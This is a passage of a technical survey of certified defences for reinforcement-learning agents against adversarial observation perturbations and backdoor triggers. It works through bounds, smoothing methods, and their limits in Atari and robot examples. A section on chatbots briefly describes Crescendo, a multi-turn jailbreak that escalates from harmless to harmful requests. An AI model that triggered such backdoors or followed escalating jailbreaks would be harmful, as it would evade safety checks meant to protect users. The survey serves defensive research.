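For an average loss of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, this requires 24,000 samples in Boxing and 20 million in Breakout. Both figures are worst cases, and the experiments needed far fewer samples, presumably because losing a rare detail seldom changes the action. The worst-case figures are still tens of thousands to tens of millions of times lower than the theorem's, and they hold however sensitive the policy is.

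### When the easy case holds

Variances are exactly zero when part of the observation never changes or is an exact function of the rest. Examples are unused memory, the fixed border of a game screen, and two readings that are always identical. The Breakout recording held 32,768 states, so the number of samples alone would not cause the drop in estimated variances near 20,000 directions. The game probably leaves thousands of directions unused, unless many recorded screens were repeats.

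A physical camera would behave differently because its pixels are noisy. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of one shade of grey, which is a variance of about 0.000015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the roughly 8,200 directions dropped in Breakout, the variance adds up to 0.13. At γ = 0.99 the approximation error is then about 3,600 times L, so the guarantee is empty unless L is below about 0.03.

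For noise between these extremes, Cai and colleagues' rate gives a better idea of the number of samples needed than the theorem does. The next table ignores constants and uses the dimensions of Boxing, variance 1 in the kept directions, and the same assumptions as before.

| Variance in each dropped direction | Approximation error | Samples by the theorem | Samples by Cai and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
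| 0.01 | 2,800 | 9 × 10⁸ | 80,000 |
| 0.0001 | 280 | 9 × 10⁸ | 800 |
| 0.000001 | 28 | 9 × 10⁸ | about 24, to span the subspace |

Since the largest possible value is 100, the guarantee is informative only in the last row. In that row, the data vary so little along the dropped directions that the subspace is easy to estimate. The theorem therefore overstates the sample requirement most when the rest of the theorem is useful, and a user who finds the approximation error acceptable can expect to need far fewer samples than the formula gives.

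### The cost of computing the projection

Even when few samples suffice, the decomposition takes on the order of D³ operations, which is about 33,000 for Boxing and 2 × 10¹³ for Breakout. Doubling the height and width of the screen would multiply the number of operations by 64.

Computing the Breakout covariance matrix from 32,768 states takes about as many operations again. During deployment, the user can reduce the 800 million multiplications per projection to about 460 million by computing only the state's component in the dropped directions and subtracting it from the state.

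A single decomposition is unlikely to account for Vyas and colleagues' running time of several days. At 100 billion operations per second, 2 × 10¹³ operations take under four minutes, and the constant factor omitted from the order notation would probably not increase that to days. The total may also include playing the clean episodes, projecting every observation and repeating the procedure for different values of n and d.

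If the unused directions are individual bytes or pixels, a user can skip the decomposition and reset the ones that never change in the recording to their usual value before the policy acts. In Boxing, this removes the same trigger with almost no computation. It would miss a direction that combines several readings, such as the difference between two sensors that always agree. Finding such directions still takes a decomposition or an equivalent computation.

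## Guarantees from limiting how much each action can change

Projection removes a trigger of any size, but only if the trigger lies in a direction that the projection eliminates. Guarantees against small perturbations instead cover changes to the observation in any direction, as long as the result stays within a perturbation set B(s). Their proofs depend on how much the policy's actions can change within that set.

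### From action probabilities to lost reward

Zhang and colleagues prove the basic result. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any true state s and at any false observation in B(s). Let R be the largest absolute reward. From every starting state, the attacker then reduces the value by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · D.

A fixed policy and a fixed attacker together act like a single new policy, which in state s chooses actions as the old policy would when given the false observation. The proof can therefore compare two policies in the same clean environment, as in the performance difference lemma. Zhang and colleagues use a related bound on the loss, in which the immediate reward lost through different actions contributes at most 2RD and the different states that follow contribute at most 2γRD/(1−γ)².

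At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, which is slightly too low because the proof omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the first part. That part is an average over state weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) turns it into a total over time. With the correction, the whole factor is 2/(1−γ)², or 20,000, the same as in the proof for projection.

An example confirms the error. An agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action, and −1 on that step and every later one. If the attacker can cause a wrong action with probability 0.00001 at each step, the loss at γ = 0.99 is 0.1998, which exceeds the published bound of 0.1980. The correction is small at this γ, but at γ = 0.5 it raises the factor from 6 to 8.

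The bound is informative only if D is tiny. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value can vary by at most 100, and the bound reaches that at D = 0.005. If they lie between −1 and 1, the value can vary by up to 200, which the bound reaches at D = 0.01. For the one-shade change to an Atari screen with L = 0.5, D could be about 0.08, which gives a bound of about 1,650.

D is also a maximum over all states, so one sensitive state can make the bound useless even if the agent never visits it. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0, which makes the bound exact, or 1, which makes it useless. Robot policies often draw their actions from a normal distribution, for which D is about 0.4 times the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation. D therefore stays below 0.005 only if the attacker can shift the mean by no more than about 1.25 per cent of a standard deviation.

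The bound is therefore rarely informative as a certificate. Zhang and colleagues mainly use it to justify a training penalty on changes in the action probabilities.

### Does pruning help?

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, combine the same bound with a Lipschitz limit on the network's sensitivity, which they compute by multiplying together the norms of its layers. Each norm measures the overall size of a layer's weights. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which cannot increase these norms, so pruning a finished network cannot increase the bound on lost value.

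The title claims more than this. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, so an attacker gains nothing by changing x. If we prune the second unit's output weight, the output becomes max(0, x), which the attacker can change. The product of the norms, which sets the upper limit on the damage, falls from 2 to about 1.4, even though the attacker can now do more damage because the true Lipschitz constant has risen from 0 to 1.

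Pedley and colleagues' own experiments support this. On a simulated walking robot, performance under attack rose at first but collapsed once they had pruned more than about half of the weights. The collapse does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover their practice of training while pruning.

The bound is also very loose. If a policy's actions have a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker can move the observation by 0.075, the bound is informative at γ = 0.99 only if the product of the norms is below about 0.17. Moving an observation by a whole unit could then move the mean action by at most 0.17. A second theorem in the paper is more useful because it replaces the maximum in D with an average over the states that the policy visits without an attacker, so sensitive states that the agent never reaches don't loosen the bound.

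### Computing the worst case exactly

If the environment is small and its probabilities are known, nobody needs a bound on D. Zhang and colleagues show that, once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the false observations in B(s), and the attacker earns whatever the agent loses. One can therefore start with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly apply the update

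V(s) ← min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|o) · [r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)].

The minimum picks the most harmful false observation, given the current guesses about later states. The update is a contraction, so it brings any two sets of guesses closer together. If they differ by at most 10 before an update at γ = 0.99, they differ by at most 9.9 afterwards. The guesses therefore converge to the policy's true worst-case value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is below 1 after 459 updates.

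Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who looks only at the current state. An attacker who remembers the whole history can do no better against a fixed, memoryless policy, because choosing the attack is then an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal strategy that uses only the current state.

Because the update includes the transition probabilities, its result depends on whether a mistake is harmless or fatal. For the earlier agent that takes a wrong action 2 per cent of the time, exact evaluation gives the true loss instead of a bound of about 400. That loss is 2 if the agent recovers at once and 67 if it cannot recover.

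Each update needs an entry for every state, which is impractical in Boxing, where the 32 bytes that the agent sees have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations.

### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

The algorithm in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* also needs a known, finite model. It finds the largest change in the sensor's error probabilities at which the loss is still acceptable. If a sensor misreads rough sand as smooth 20 per cent of the time, a permitted change of 0.1 means the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.

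A larger permitted change gives the attacker more options, so the worst-case loss can never decrease. The algorithm can therefore find the largest change with acceptable loss by repeatedly halving the search range. It tries 0.5, then 0.75 if the loss was acceptable or 0.25 if it was not, and ten such steps narrow the answer to within 0.001. At each step, it has to find the worst error probabilities within the permitted change.

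The difficulty of that inner problem depends on whether the attacker can react to what has already happened. The paper's example is a rover that measures the grain size and texture of sand before deciding whether to cross. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in any other kind. Suppose the grains are large and angular. If the rover has read the size correctly, a false report of "smooth" makes it cross and get stuck. If it has misread the size as small, the same false report makes it go around safely.

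An attacker who has to fix one error rate in advance causes both outcomes, while one who can react to the history gives the false report only when it does harm. The paper's algorithm analyses this stronger attacker in polynomial time, but can take exponential time for the fixed-rate attacker. A policy that tolerates a given change from the stronger attacker also tolerates it from the weaker one. The experiments include problems with tens of thousands of states.

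In this analysis, the attacker can only adjust the probabilities of observations that a state already produces. If a sensor is perfect, each state produces exactly one observation and there is nothing to adjust. The algorithm would then report that the policy tolerates any change, even if one false observation would make it fail. The analysis therefore suits worn or badly calibrated sensors much better than deliberate attacks.

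### Certifying one action at a time

For larger tasks, researchers have mostly certified single actions. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) describe CARRL, a method for deep Q-networks. CARRL assumes the true state lies within a known distance of the observation. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the network's value estimate over all states within that distance, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

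Suppose a robot measures the distance to an obstacle as 0.5 metres, and the measurement may be off by up to 0.3 metres. The true distance x is then between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. The robot's network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 0.4 − x), and estimates the value of driving on as 10 − 40h and the value of waiting as 6 − 5h.

1. At the observed distance, h is 0. Driving on is worth 10 and waiting 6, so an ordinary agent drives on.
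2. Over the whole interval, 0.4 − x lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so h lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. Driving on is therefore worth at least 2 and waiting at least 5, so CARRL waits.

The same intervals cap every action's estimated value at 10, so the network's estimate for waiting is at most 5 below its estimate for the best action.

In a larger network, plain intervals quickly become too wide because they allow every unit to take its worst value at the same time, even when two units always cancel out. CARRL reduces this problem by tracking how each unit depends on the observation, using one linear function to bound the unit's output from above and another to bound it from below. Computing the exact limits is NP-complete, so it is too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

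CARRL's lower bounds apply to the network's estimates, which may be wrong. Even an accurate estimate would assume true observations from the next step onwards, since a standard Q-network learns the value of an action without an attacker. A lower bound of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot earns 5 if the attack continues. CARRL can still help where its certificate doesn't apply. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, CARRL increased the time an agent balanced a pole from 141 to 180 steps under random noise, although much of that noise exceeded the 0.05 error the method allowed for.

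*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies that the action does not change at all. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the observation, then averages the network's estimates for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest average. Averaging over noise keeps the averages from changing quickly as the observation changes.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible estimate is 0 and the highest is 1. The action then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length of at most

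r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the certified radius r is about 0.25σ.

Covering the one-shade change to an Atari screen, which has an L2 length of 0.33, would require a σ of about 1.3. Brightness only runs from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would obscure the picture and bring the two averages closer together, which shrinks the radius again. Wu and colleagues point out this trade-off, and the best σ depends on the task.

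The averages also come from a finite number of copies. With 600 copies, each average is accurate to within about 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. The certificate must therefore use 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, which halves the radius. Because the true range of a Q-network's estimates is unknown, Wu and colleagues measure it on a sample of states and clip any estimate that falls outside the measured range. The theorem therefore still applies if the sample missed the extremes.

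### One uncertified step

Certifying individual actions does not certify the total reward. Suppose a user records a clean run of 1,000 steps and certifies 999 of the actions. At the remaining step, an attacker can change the action and so the next state. The agent then passes through states outside the recording, where the user has not computed any certificates. In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, changing a single action at the start reduces the value from 99 to 1.

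A user can still get a bound if uncertified steps are rare enough. Before the first uncertified step, the attacker cannot change any action, so the attacked run is the same as a clean run. The expected loss is therefore at most the largest possible value times the share of clean episodes that contain an uncertified step. If that share is 2 per cent, the expected loss is at most 2 per cent of the largest possible value. This is far tighter than the total variation bound, and the user can estimate the share from clean runs.

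Most long tasks probably have weak moments in every episode. In the game Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius rises and falls periodically, so a policy is likely to pass through its most fragile states repeatedly. For one of their reward certificates, they follow every alternative action from each uncertified step, but with two possible actions each time, 20 such steps already give about a million branches.

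### Following a whole episode with a learned model

Bounding the reward over several steps requires knowing which state each changed action leads to. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri train a second network to predict the next state. Their method, CAROL, then passes boxes of states, each defined by a lower and an upper limit on every coordinate, through the policy and this network together.

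They illustrate the calculation with a one-dimensional task. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the number it observes, and the reward and the next state both equal the state plus the action. The next state also includes random noise with mean zero. Without an attacker, the expected rewards are 2 and 4, a total of 6. The attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5.

| | First step | Second step |
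|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Observation, and so action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The two lower limits add up to 4, so no attacker can push the expected total below 4. The second column starts from every state that the first attack could have caused, while certificates for single actions don't account for those states.

In a real task the model is only approximate, so CAROL widens the box at every step to allow for the model's error. Yang and colleagues call the resulting bound probabilistically sound. Their theorem subtracts two corrections from the computed lower limit.

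One correction accounts for chance variation in the sampled runs. With 25 runs and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the lower limits across runs.

The other covers steps where the model's error exceeds the margin. Yang and colleagues measured the error on states visited by random policies and chose a margin that covered 90 per cent of cases. The theorem then guarantees only a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the model stays within the margin for ten steps. For the remaining 65 per cent, it subtracts a constant that depends on the largest model error anywhere and can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Sampling cannot measure that largest error, especially since an attacker may drive the agent into states that random policies never reach.

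The paper's certified rewards are the computed lower limits without either correction, so they are sound for the learned model with its margin, but not quite for the real environment. The theorem also assumes that the environment's randomness is the same in every state, which would not hold on a floor with one slippery patch.

The boxes grow at each step, partly because the attacker can do more damage over time and partly because of overestimation. Yang and colleagues trained their policies against perturbations of 0.05 to 0.075 but certified them only against 1/255, or about 0.004. Even for these smaller perturbations, the bounds became poor after 10 steps for a simulated four-legged robot and after 20 for a simulated running robot. Episodes in these tasks normally last up to 1,000 steps.

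### Certifying safety through the predicted state

A bound on reward can still allow a particular harmful event, so Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) certify safety separately in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*. Whether a car has hit a wall depends on its true position, and a collision is hard to define in terms of camera pixels. They therefore split the policy into one part that predicts the true state from the image and another that chooses an action from that prediction.

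This makes the effect of an attack easier to describe. Suppose a small change to the image provably moves the predicted position by at most 0.2 metres. We can then check whether the car stays clear of the wall when its position estimate is off by up to 0.2 metres at every step, which involves a few numbers rather than thousands of pixels.

The method needs access to the true state only during training. It assumes a deterministic environment, and its certificate covers a fixed number of steps. A simulator can easily meet the first two conditions, but a car on a wet road is not deterministic.

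### Conversations with language models

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) applies the state-adversarial MDP to chatbots. The state is a list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far, and the attacker alters the user's messages. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that all of the first k replies are safe.

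The simplest bound multiplies the probabilities that each reply is safe. If every reply is safe with probability at least p, regardless of the conversation so far and what the attacker does, then k replies are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, that is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. Liu and colleagues show that this bound is exact when the turns are independent, so a tighter bound requires an assumption about how conversations develop.

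They first assume that conversations stay mostly within a few modes, or clusters of similar conversations. In their example, a reply is safe with probability 0.98 within a mode and 0.7 when the conversation changes mode. With three changes in 20 turns, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. They compare this with the simple bound p²⁰, which is about 0.12 for p = 0.9. But their definition of p covers the turns that change mode, so p cannot exceed 0.7, and the simple bound is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

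The whole improvement therefore comes from the limit on mode changes. If the attacker could change mode on every turn, the new bound would also be 0.0008. The limit is a strong assumption for a chatbot, because its users choose what to talk about.

The second assumption, safety persistence, is that with probability at least β, each reply is safe and preserves a fixed share of the conversation's distance from becoming unsafe. This gives a bound of βᵏ, which Liu and colleagues describe as an improvement whenever β is larger than p. But β cannot be larger than p if both numbers are exact, because every reply that meets the condition for β is also safe. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they estimated β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, a difference well within the error of estimates based on about 100 samples.

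Sampling is a more general problem, because the theorems require the lowest probability of a safe reply over every conversation in a mode and every permitted message, and 100 random samples can easily miss the worst case. Liu and colleagues also found the modes by clustering 500 harmless conversations, which may be very different from the ones an attacker creates. Without a proof that covers the unsampled cases, the final numbers are closer to estimates than certificates.

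The certificate also covers only a narrow set of attacks. In the main experiments, the attacker could change at most five characters in each message, which allows typing errors and small insertions but not a different request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite Crescendo, an attack that moves step by step from harmless questions to harmful ones and succeeds almost every time in fewer than ten turns.

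## Guarantees on total reward from adding noise to observations

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem of uncertified steps with policy smoothing, which certifies the episode as a whole and allows for the attacker changing some actions. The method doesn't require a Lipschitz limit, a model of the environment or access to the network's weights, and its bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ)². But the agent has to act on noisy observations.

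### From noisy episodes to a guarantee

At every step, the agent adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in its observation, then acts on the noisy observation. The user calculates the certificate in three steps.

1. Play many episodes with the noise but without an attacker, and record the total reward of each.
2. Choose a reward threshold, find the share of episodes that reached it, and lower that share slightly to allow for sampling error. Call the result p.
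3. Reduce p to allow for the attacker's budget B, which limits the L2 length of all the changes to the observations.

Under any attack within the budget, the probability of reaching the threshold is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For example, suppose the smoothed policy wins a game with probability 0.9 and the attacker's budget equals σ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the policy wins under attack with probability at least Φ(1.28 − 1), which is 0.61.

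| Success rate without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The last row is the best result a user can demonstrate with 10,000 episodes. Even if all of them succeed, the true success rate might be as low as 0.9997 at 95 per cent confidence. The certified rate then falls below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ. Success in all of a million episodes would raise that limit only to about 4.5σ.

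The limit exists because an attack can make rare failures common. With B = 3σ, a failure that happens once in 10,000 clean episodes, and that the user may never have seen, could happen in 24 per cent of attacked episodes.

For a game with many possible scores, the user applies the formula at every threshold and adds up the results. Suppose an agent scores 0, 10, 20 or 30, and scores at least 10 with probability 0.99, at least 20 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.5. Its expected score is 10 × (0.99 + 0.9 + 0.5), or 23.9. With B = σ, the three probabilities fall to 0.91, 0.61 and 0.16, which gives a certified expected score of 16.8.

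Sampling error weakens the guarantee more here because the estimates must hold at every threshold at once. With 10,000 episodes, applying a standard inequality lowers every estimated probability by 0.014. For the pole-balancing task Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues instead estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, which gave slightly better certificates.

### An attacker who adapts

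Researchers first developed this kind of certificate for image classifiers. A classifier receives one image, so the attacker has to choose the perturbation before seeing the noise. The possible noisy images form a round cloud in the space of all images. The attack moves the whole cloud without changing its shape, so the proof only has to compare two identical clouds a distance B apart.

In an episode, the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation. The attacker might then shift the second observation one way if that noise was high and the other way if it was low. Because the shift depends on the earlier noise, the joint distribution of the noisy observations is no longer isotropic, and the proof used for classifiers does not apply.

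Kumar and colleagues solve this with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The original 1933 lemma identifies the event that the attack makes least likely, among all events that have probability p without the attack. That event consists of the outcomes whose probability density falls by the largest proportion under the attack. The adaptive proof reduces every attacker to a very simple one.

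1. An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, because some fixed choice always does at least as much harm as the average.
2. Once everything before the last two perturbations is fixed, the remaining noise is again a round cloud. In the worst case, the harm depends on how far the cloud moves and not on the direction. The attacker can therefore combine the two perturbations into one of the same total length, at the earlier step.
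3. Repeating this backwards through the episode puts the whole budget into the first number of the first observation.
4. What remains is a comparison of two bell curves of width σ with their centres B apart, which gives the formula.

A real attacker would rarely benefit from using its whole perturbation budget on one pixel at the start. The proof shows only that no adaptive strategy can lower the success rate below the level this simple attacker reaches in the worst possible game.

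### Tight for the worst game, loose for long ones

Kumar and colleagues call their certificate tight because they can construct a one-step game in which it is exact. The agent takes the good action if the first number in its noisy observation is below a cut-off, which they set so that this happens with probability p. An attacker who adds B to that number reduces the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Improving the formula therefore requires more information about the game than p.

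For a particular game, the certificate can still be far too pessimistic. It gave useful results for a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically about 100 steps, but not for the full game, which ends when one side has 21 goals. In the worst-case game, one perturbation can ruin all later rewards, but in Pong it mostly affects the current goal, so an attacker has to keep perturbing observations to do more damage.

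Suppose a game has 36 independent rounds, the agent wins each with probability 0.9, and the attacker has a total budget of 6σ. Certifying each round separately would guarantee about 22 wins on average, no matter how the attacker divides the budget. Certifying the whole game from 10,000 recorded games would guarantee less than one win on average, because even a success rate of 0.9997 falls to 0.005 under that budget.

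### The budget covers the whole episode

For an episode of T steps, the attacker has to satisfy

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B,

where ε_t is the change at step t. The attacker decides how to divide the budget and may save it for the moments that matter, such as when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle.

Many other papers give the attacker a fixed budget b at every step, for a total of b√T over T steps, so an episode four times as long requires twice the total budget. The one-shade change to an Atari screen has a length of 0.33. Repeating it for 100 steps requires a total budget of 3.3, and repeating it for 10,000 steps requires 33. To certify a success rate of one half from 10,000 episodes that all succeed, σ would have to be about 1 for 100-step episodes and almost 10 for 10,000-step episodes, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

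Atari agents usually see the last four frames together. Kumar and colleagues count each frame's alteration toward the attack's total size only once, when the frame first appears, though the alteration stays in the agent's memory as long as the frame does. Counting it at all four steps would double the measured size of the same attack.

### Averages and percentiles in CROP

Wu and colleagues developed two ways of certifying total reward around the same time, both with a budget of b per step. The simpler one, global smoothing, uses the same noisy policy as Kumar and colleagues. One version bounds the average reward by subtracting

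(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) · √(2/π) · b√T/σ

from the clean average. This guarantees nothing once b√T exceeds about 1.25σ, and the paper itself calls the bound too loose to be of practical use.

The other version of the guarantee bounds a percentile of the total reward. With b = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 500 steps, b√T/σ is 2.24, and Φ(−2.24) is about 0.013. The median reward under attack is therefore at least the 1.3rd percentile of the clean rewards. With 10,000 recorded episodes and an allowance for sampling error, this lower bound is about the 110th-lowest reward. It does not limit how low rewards can fall in the worst half of attacked episodes, but it also does not depend on the highest and lowest rewards that the game allows.

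Wu and colleagues warn that global smoothing does not cover adaptive attackers, because their proof fixes the noise in advance. The adaptive lemma removes this limitation. A budget of b per step adds up to at most b√T over T steps, so the same percentile formula applies with B = b√T. The lemma also justifies the bound on the average total reward and halves the amount subtracted in that bound.

### Searching every possible trajectory

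CROP's other method is a tree search that uses the same averaged value estimates as its per-action certificates. From these estimates, the user computes how large a perturbation would have to be to make each alternative action possible. The search starts from one state and follows every action the attacker could cause within the budget, then does the same from each state it reaches. The lowest total reward found on any path is the certificate.

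To certify larger budgets, the search keeps a list of the actions that require a larger perturbation than the current budget allows, and adds them in order of the perturbation they require. If rewards are never negative, it can abandon a path as soon as its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. Even so, the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Wu and colleagues report running times from a few hours to five days for 200 steps of an Atari game. For Cartpole and a driving simulator, where almost every step earns a reward, they certified only ten steps.

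The environment must be deterministic, and the user must be able to return it to an earlier state. If an action could have several outcomes, the search would have to follow all of them. The certificate also covers only the chosen starting state.

These conditions make the problem partly artificial. In a deterministic game with a known start, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions, ignore the screen, and so be immune to every observation attack. Kumar and colleagues ruled out this solution by using a version of the Atari games that randomly repeats the agent's previous action.

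Sampling error accumulates too. Wu and colleagues allow a 5 per cent chance of error at each state and give the confidence of the whole certificate as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states in the search that an attacker could exploit. That is 49 per cent for 14 states and 0.6 per cent for 100. Their threat model allows a perturbation at every step, although they expect N to be small because attackers can usually disturb only a few. Allowing a 0.05/N chance of error at each state would fix this by keeping the overall confidence at 95 per cent. Even for a million states, the margin on each average would widen only from about 1.2 to 2.9 per cent of the range of values.

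### Other norms and attacks on actions

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023) replace the separate thresholds with a single optimisation. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is, and the noise limits how far these probabilities can move. They find the lowest expected reward over all sets of probabilities within that limit, including some that no attacker could produce. The problem is convex and reduces to finding two numbers. They use 1,000 noisy episodes to set these numbers, then calculate the bound from 10,000 others at 99 per cent confidence.

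In their experiments, this certified higher rewards than policy smoothing, especially at large budgets in the Atari game Freeway. They also argue that their bound is never worse. But there is little room to improve on policy smoothing. In a one-step game whose reward falls steadily as the first number in the noisy observation rises, adding up Kumar and colleagues' thresholds gives exactly the expected reward under attack. With unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only the clean distribution of rewards can do better, so any gain must come from handling sampling error more efficiently.

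One constraint in the optimisation depends on the lowest possible reward. If a user takes this value from the recorded episodes rather than from the rules of the game, the certificate does not account for failures too rare to appear in the recording, which a strong attacker can make common.

Mu and colleagues also cover attackers with a limited L1 budget, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers. This adds less than it might seem, since the L2 length of a change is never greater than its L1 length. Policy smoothing with budget B therefore already covers an L1 budget of B, and its bound is better. ReCePS measures the effect of an L1 attack by total variation distance, which is 0.38 for a budget of σ. A success rate of 0.9 then falls to 0.52, compared with 0.61 from policy smoothing. (The published formula for this distance seems to contain a misprint, since it gives 0.32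 when there is no attack at all.)

Their certificate for actions is more novel. The attacker changes the agent's intended action at a limited number of steps, and the defence makes the agent randomly deviate from its intended action. Suppose there are two actions and the agent takes the unintended one 10 per cent of the time. Swapping the intended action at one step makes any given episode at most nine times as likely. If the agent fails in 1 per cent of episodes without an attack, it fails in at most 9 per cent after one swap and at most 81 per cent after two.

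The same argument applies to observations, although Mu and colleagues do not use it that way. A trigger shown at one step counts as one swap, whatever its size or direction, so this guarantee covers triggers that projection cannot remove. But it quickly becomes useless. If the agent sees four frames at a time, one false frame can affect four decisions, and the factor of nine becomes 6,561. In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, where one wrong action ruins the episode, the random actions would themselves cause much of the damage an attacker intends.

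Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to users who dislike risk. In place of the expected reward, they bound

(1/β) · log(expected value of e^(β · total reward)), with β below 0,

which gives extra weight to bad episodes. With β = −0.05, the earlier policy that earns 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest scores about 57 on this measure, instead of 95. They also found that training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified rewards, particularly at large budgets, while too much made the policy overcautious and lowered them again.

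### What the noise costs

All these reward certificates apply to the policy that acts with the added noise. A larger σ lets the user certify a larger budget but makes the observations harder to use. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off, reporting that the certified reward is well below what the same agent earns without noise and drops rapidly to zero as the budget grows.

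The usual remedy is to train the policy with the same noise it will face later. Wang and colleagues also add a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for keeping its action stable under perturbation at each step. This can make training unstable, so a second network learns the values of actions in the ordinary way and the policy learns to imitate its choices. They report up to twice the certified reward of earlier training methods. The certificate is the same, but the policy performs better under the noise.

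The guarantee also isn't tied to the best achievable reward. If an optimal policy earns 100 and the smoothed policy earns 20, a certificate of 19 shows that attackers can do little further damage, but it doesn't account for the 80 by which the smoothed policy already falls short. Bharti and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, measures the loss from the clean optimum.

As with projection, the user needs recordings from a representative environment without attackers. These are easy to collect in simulation. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes take a little over an hour for one-goal Pong and about 11 hours for the full game. A robot whose episodes last a minute would have to run continuously for a week to record 10,000 episodes, and would have to record them again after every change to the policy.

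### Dimension

The policy smoothing formula does not include the number of dimensions D. If σ = 1 and the smoothed policy wins 90 per cent of its games without an attack, it will win at least 61 per cent against an adversary with an L2 budget of 1, whether the observation has four numbers or 7,056. The number of episodes needed does not depend on D either, unlike the number of clean samples in the theorem about projection.

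Dimension matters again when the attacker has a limit per pixel. Changing each of D pixel values by η produces an L2 distance of η√D, so an L2 budget of B covers per-pixel changes of only B/√D. A budget of 1.6 for one frame covers a shift of 4.9 shades of grey on an 84 by 84 screen, but only 1.3 shades on a 210 by 160 colour screen with three values per pixel. If the budget applies to a whole episode of T steps, the per-pixel change it covers shrinks by a further factor of √T. Over 250 steps on the smaller screen, a budget of 1.6 covers less than a third of a shade.

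This comparison keeps σ fixed, but a policy can sometimes tolerate more noise when it has more pixels. If doubling the height and width of a screen adds no new information, the policy can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The user can then double σ and certify twice the L2 budget, so the per-pixel limit stays the same. If the extra dimensions are new sensors that measure different things, averaging does not help and the limit shrinks as 1/√D.

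### Triggers beside certified budgets

Policy smoothing assumes nothing about the policy, so its guarantee also applies to backdoor policies. Any trigger whose total length is within B counts as an ordinary perturbation, even if it lies inside the safe subspace. However, most triggers are too large for the guarantee to cover.

In Bharti and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the trigger was a 6 by 6 patch. If the patch changes all 36 pixels from black to white, the change has an L2 length of √36, or 6, in one frame and √144, or 12, over four frames.

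| Change to an 84 by 84 screen | One frame | Four frames | 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shade of grey on every pixel | 0.33 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| Full-contrast 3 by 3 patch | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Full-contrast 6 by 6 patch | 6 | 12 | 60 |

The largest budget for which Wu and colleagues report a certified reward above zero on Freeway is 1.5 per step. That is enough to turn two black pixels white, or to show the 6 by 6 patch at a quarter of its full contrast. Showing the patch at full contrast in a single frame would require four times that budget. Over 200 steps, changes of 1.5 per step have a combined l2 norm of about 21, but the attacker cannot use more than 1.5 in any one frame.

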